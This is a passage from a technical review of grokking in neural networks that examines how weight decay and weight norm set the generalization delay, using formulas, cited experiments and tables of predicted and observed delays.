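In language-model pretraining, training longer is no substitute for stronger weight decay. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to get the lowest loss on unseen text, with no limit on compute. At the usual λ of 0.1, too many passes through the data made the models worse, and the best λ for their largest models was 3.2. They estimate that their best recipe needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one. Tuned weight decay and larger models together account for a factor of 2.29, and ensembling, which averages the outputs of separately trained models, accounts for the other factor of about 2.26. These figures extrapolate to unlimited model size and number of models. With the models they actually trained, the savings were 2.09-fold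 for a single model and 3.75-fold for an ensemble of five. Weight decay's own share of the 2.29 is uncertain but probably large, because bigger models barely helped at λ = 0.1. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also saw a large gain at a fixed model size, with loss falling from 3.88 to 3.42 when they tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of passes together. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, fitted a formula to their experiments in which halving the dataset raises the best λ by a factor of about 1.8. All of these results are gradual improvements in loss, not grokking. They support the idea that weight decay saves data in general, but they don't show that λ changes the critical dataset size in modular arithmetic.

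## Theory and direct manipulation of weight norm

Researchers have tried to predict the grokking delay from how far the weights have to shrink, and to change it by controlling the size of the weights directly. Both should be possible if weight decay speeds up grokking by shrinking the weights.

The idea grew out of *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), in which Liu, Kitouni and colleagues trained small networks over a range of settings, including learning rate and weight decay. They sorted the results into four phases: comprehension (generalizing without much delay), grokking, memorization, and confusion, in which the network fails even on its training set. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorization, so a change in weight decay could move a network into or out of it.

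Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, then proposed a cause for the delay. They trained networks at a fixed weight norm, rescaling the weights after every step, and compared the training and test losses at different norms. Plotted against norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the norm is too small and stays near zero at every larger norm. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near a particular norm, w_c. A network whose norm is well above w_c can therefore fit its training data without generalizing. The training loss then barely changes the weights, but weight decay slowly shrinks their norm toward w_c.

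Liu and colleagues also used this picture to produce grokking where it doesn't normally occur. They cut the MNIST set of handwritten digits from 60,000 training images to 1,000 and started the network with unusually large weights. Test accuracy improved long after the network had fit the training images.

### Calculating the delay

Suppose that after memorization the loss no longer moves the weights, so that weight decay acts alone. Each AdamW step then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. If the norm starts at w₀, after t steps it is

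w(t) = w₀(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ w₀ exp(−ηλt)

Setting w(t) equal to w_c and solving for t gives the delay:

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

Halving λ doubles the delay, while a larger starting norm matters much less. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, doubling the starting norm adds only about 690 steps.

Liu and colleagues tested how generalization time depends on λ with a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The time was proportional to 1/λ over roughly two orders of magnitude. On MNIST, the relation held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts. The researchers suggest this is due to implicit regularization, the tendency of the training process itself to produce simpler solutions.

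The ten-seed sweep by Truong and colleagues also recorded weight norms, so it can be used to test the whole formula. They report squared norms, which doubles the logarithm of the ratio. At λ = 1 the log ratio of squared norms was 2.28, so the predicted delay is (2.28/2)/0.001 = 1,140 steps. The observed delays below are approximate, calculated from averages in the paper.

| λ | Log ratio of squared norms | Predicted delay (steps) | Observed delay (steps) |
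|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 2.37 | 3,950 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2,400 | 2,150 |
| 1.0 | 2.28 | 1,140 | 990 |

Every prediction is within about 20% of the observed delay, which is good for a formula with no fitted constants. But the formula can't forecast the delay, because it requires the final norm, which is known only after the network has grokked. Truong and colleagues also built a predictor that can be used at the moment of memorization, and its average error was 34.6%.

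The formula also suggests that the runs at λ = 0.01 stopped too early. With a log ratio similar to the one at λ = 0.1, Truong and colleagues' networks would have needed nearly 100,000 steps. By the same scaling, Manir and Rupa's transformer would have needed about two million, five times as many as it was trained for. Neither failure shows that networks would never grok at λ = 0.01.

The formula does worse elsewhere in the same study. At λ = 2, the squared norm was about 600 both at memorization and at the end, so the formula predicts almost no delay, yet the three seeds that grokked took more than 40,000 steps. When Truong and colleagues varied the modulus from 53 to 127, the average delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, while the formula predicts a fall from about 1,680 to 1,010, less than half as large.

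Weight decay doesn't fully determine how fast the norm shrinks. Truong and colleagues fitted a shrinkage rate of about 0.0014 per step to the squared norm, compared it with ηλ = 0.001, and concluded that AdamW amplifies the decay. But weight decay alone should shrink the squared norm at a rate of 2ηλ, or 0.002. The measured rate is slower, presumably because the optimizer was still increasing the magnitude of some weights.

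In this theory, the amount of data and λ have separate effects. Liu and colleagues found that, in a toy addition model, the network has to move along a boundary in the training loss to reach the general solution. The boundary leads to that solution with 45 or 55 training examples but not with 25 or 35, however long training continues. Weight decay affects only how fast the network moves along the boundary. As in the circuit-efficiency theory, a higher λ therefore saves time but does not reduce the amount of data needed at convergence.

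### Momentum and feature learning

The formula changes when the optimizer uses momentum. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the case of a linear model trained with squared loss and a momentum coefficient β. Some changes to the weights leave every training prediction the same but alter predictions on unseen examples. Once the model has fit its training data, only weight decay acts in those directions, and for weak decay the time it needs is proportional to

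(1 − β) / (ηλ)

This applies to coupled decay, which passes through the momentum. At β = 0.9, the factor 1 − β is 0.1, which matches the earlier estimate for Manir and Rupa's SGD runs. With decoupled decay, the factor disappears.

Kim also trained a small nonlinear network on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). All of them used the same initial weights and training set, so the result gives little information about variation between seeds. The theory does not cover adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, or grokking without weight decay.

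Kim's linear model cannot learn new features, yet it produces a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive the same scaling from feature learning. They point out that finding this scaling in a real network is therefore not evidence that the network is simply shrinking toward a smaller solution.

In their account, weight decay leaves a small error on the training data even after accuracy reaches 100%, because it keeps pulling the outputs toward zero. The error is largest for the parts of the task that the network's current features represent poorly. For a network with one hidden layer, the fraction of each part left unlearned is

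2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ measures how strongly the network can adjust its output in that direction, and λ is rescaled to match the loss. If λ = 0.01, a well-represented part with Λ = 1 keeps an error of about 2%, while one with Λ = 0.02 keeps 50%. The remaining error drives the growth of the missing features, at a pace set by ηλ. With too much decay, the features can't grow strong enough to generalize.

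Pracher and colleagues tested this on a grid of 84 by 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, using addition modulo 23. The networks that grokked followed the predicted scaling, and grokking stopped above a certain λ. But the researchers fitted the boundaries between outcomes to the grid rather than predicting them from measured features, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, if the theory is right, weight decay may help build the general solution as well as remove the memorized one.

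### Holding the norm fixed

A correlation between falling norm and generalization can't show which causes which. In an early intervention reported in *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues started a transformer with its weights at 0.8 times their usual size and held the norm there throughout training on addition modulo 113. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, so there was almost no grokking.

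Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained an MLP on 40% of the addition table modulo 59, with AdamW and λ = 1. In ordinary runs, the MLP grokked at a weight norm of about 54.6, which varied by only 1–2% across training fractions. They then repeated the training but, at some point after memorization, began rescaling all the weights after every step to hold the norm at various multiples of its usual value. They ran each setting with 16 seeds and a budget of 30,000 steps.

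| Held norm, relative to usual | Median steps to grok, η = 0.001 | Median steps to grok, η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm they were held at, but took much longer at larger norms. At η = 0.001, the median time rose almost 19-fold from the smallest norm to the largest. The true increase is slightly greater, because a few of the slowest runs hadn't finished. Increasing the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Between 0.85 and 1.25 times the usual norm, the time grew exponentially, roughly doubling for every additional 0.1. Above 1.25 times, it grew more slowly.

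These results contradict the simplest reading of *Omnigrok*, that a network must reach a particular norm before it can generalize. The usual norm is the one an ordinary run happens to have when it generalizes. At η = 0.001, no network held at 1.30 times that norm grokked within 20,000 steps, so an experiment that stopped there would have seemed to confirm a hard limit on the norm.

The norm has to stay high or low to have this effect. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue normally, the grokking time stayed within about 15% of an ordinary run's. Networks held at their usual norm took about as long to grok as networks left alone, so rescaling itself does not cause the delay.

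Changing λ alters how fast the norm falls and where it settles, and both keep changing as the network learns. When the norm is held fixed, λ has almost no effect, because the rescaling undoes AdamW's uniform shrinkage almost exactly. The experiment therefore shows that the norm affects grokking time, but it doesn't measure how much of weight decay's benefit comes from its effect on the norm.

Data from Truong and colleagues cast doubt on their claim that no weight decay setting can reach the slow, high-norm states. The comparison used only λ = 1 and above, but in another experiment networks with λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, almost exactly the norm held in the 1.15 row of the table. Weaker decay probably slows grokking partly by keeping networks in this range for longer.

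Normalization layers weaken the effect of weight norm on grokking time. A layer such as LayerNorm rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before it leaves its output nearly unchanged. The total norm is then a poor guide to what the network computes. In a small attention model with LayerNorm, fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the grokking time by a factor of about two at most. After Truong and colleagues removed LayerNorm, raising the fixed norm from 0.85 to 1.15 times its usual value increased the median time from 718 steps to 73,966.

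The effect also depends on the task. In sparse parity, networks must determine whether a few hidden positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The norm at which networks grokked this task shifted with the amount of training data, and holding the norm high had about the same effect as using weaker decay.

### Grokking without weight decay

The main evidence against weight norm as a general explanation is that some networks grok without weight decay. Examples include the 2022 division curve, Gromov's network, and a network in *Omnigrok* that predicts a property of molecules. The *Omnigrok* network started with weights three times the standard size, and its test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps.

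In some cases the norm even rises. Truong and colleagues review several of these results. Golechha (2024) observed grokking on images and movie reviews without weight decay while the norm increased, and concluded that the norm only correlates with grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced grokking with regularizers that favor sparse or low-rank weights instead of small ones, and the norm often grew while their networks generalized. They also found that adding depth could cause grokking without any explicit regularizer.

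Weight norm can also fail to track generalization when weight decay is on. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained MLPs of 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST training sets of different sizes. The norms changed in nearly the same way during training even when test accuracy differed greatly. The rank of the network's internal features, roughly the number of independent directions they use, tracked generalization better. This is strong evidence against inferring generalization from the norm alone, but weaker evidence against the norm having a causal role, since the same norm could have different effects with different amounts of data.

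Thilak and colleagues attribute grokking without weight decay to the slingshot, a cycle in which training switches between stable and unstable periods while the norm of the last layer grows and then levels off. Fan and colleagues saw no such plateaus in their deep networks, but they trained those networks with weight decay. Slingshots may therefore be one route to grokking, but they don't seem necessary.

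Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues explain in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) why networks without regularization often fail to grok. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss just by making its outputs larger. Eventually the computer rounds the remaining loss to zero, the gradient vanishes, and learning stops. When they changed the calculation to prevent this, networks grokked without weight decay. In such cases weight decay may help simply by keeping the outputs small enough for training to continue.

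Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, meaning the size of each update relative to the weights. Smaller weights make the same update relatively larger, which could explain why shrinking them speeds up learning. The norm-holding experiment suggests this is not the full explanation for networks without normalization. Raising the held norm from 1.00 to 1.30 made each update only about 23% smaller relative to the weights, but slowed grokking nearly sevenfold. Raising the learning rate eightfold had a much smaller effect. The argument should apply better to networks with normalization layers, where the scale of many weights matters mainly because it changes the relative size of the updates.

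The clearest theoretical counterexample is a theorem by Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. In their model, each example has one informative feature, equal to the correct label (+1 or −1) times a small number ε, and many noise features unrelated to the label. The model quickly scores well on the training set by using chance correlations in the noise. It learns the informative feature much more slowly because the signal is weak. With n examples and d noise features, where d is less than n, the delay is proportional to

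1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

The delay occurs even when λ is zero. Adding weight decay makes it longer, and too much prevents the model from reaching the target accuracy. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, the theorem implies that any λ above about 0.00017 keeps test accuracy below 95%.

This happens because the general solution needs larger weights than the memorizing one. The model multiplies the informative feature by two weights, u and v, and uses the feature fully when εuv = 1. At ε = 0.01, the smallest weights that satisfy this are u = v = 10, which have a combined squared norm of 200. The noise weights that fit the training set have a squared norm of only about 9. Weight decay therefore favors the memorizing solution here, whereas in modular addition it favors the general one.

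To explain such cases, Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a weak preference for efficient circuits. This would explain why networks trained on MNIST with very small λ generalized sooner than the delay formula predicts. It cannot explain why Gning and Dohmatob's model learns the general solution, which is the less efficient one in their setup. Their model learns it because the noise features alone cannot fit the training labels exactly.
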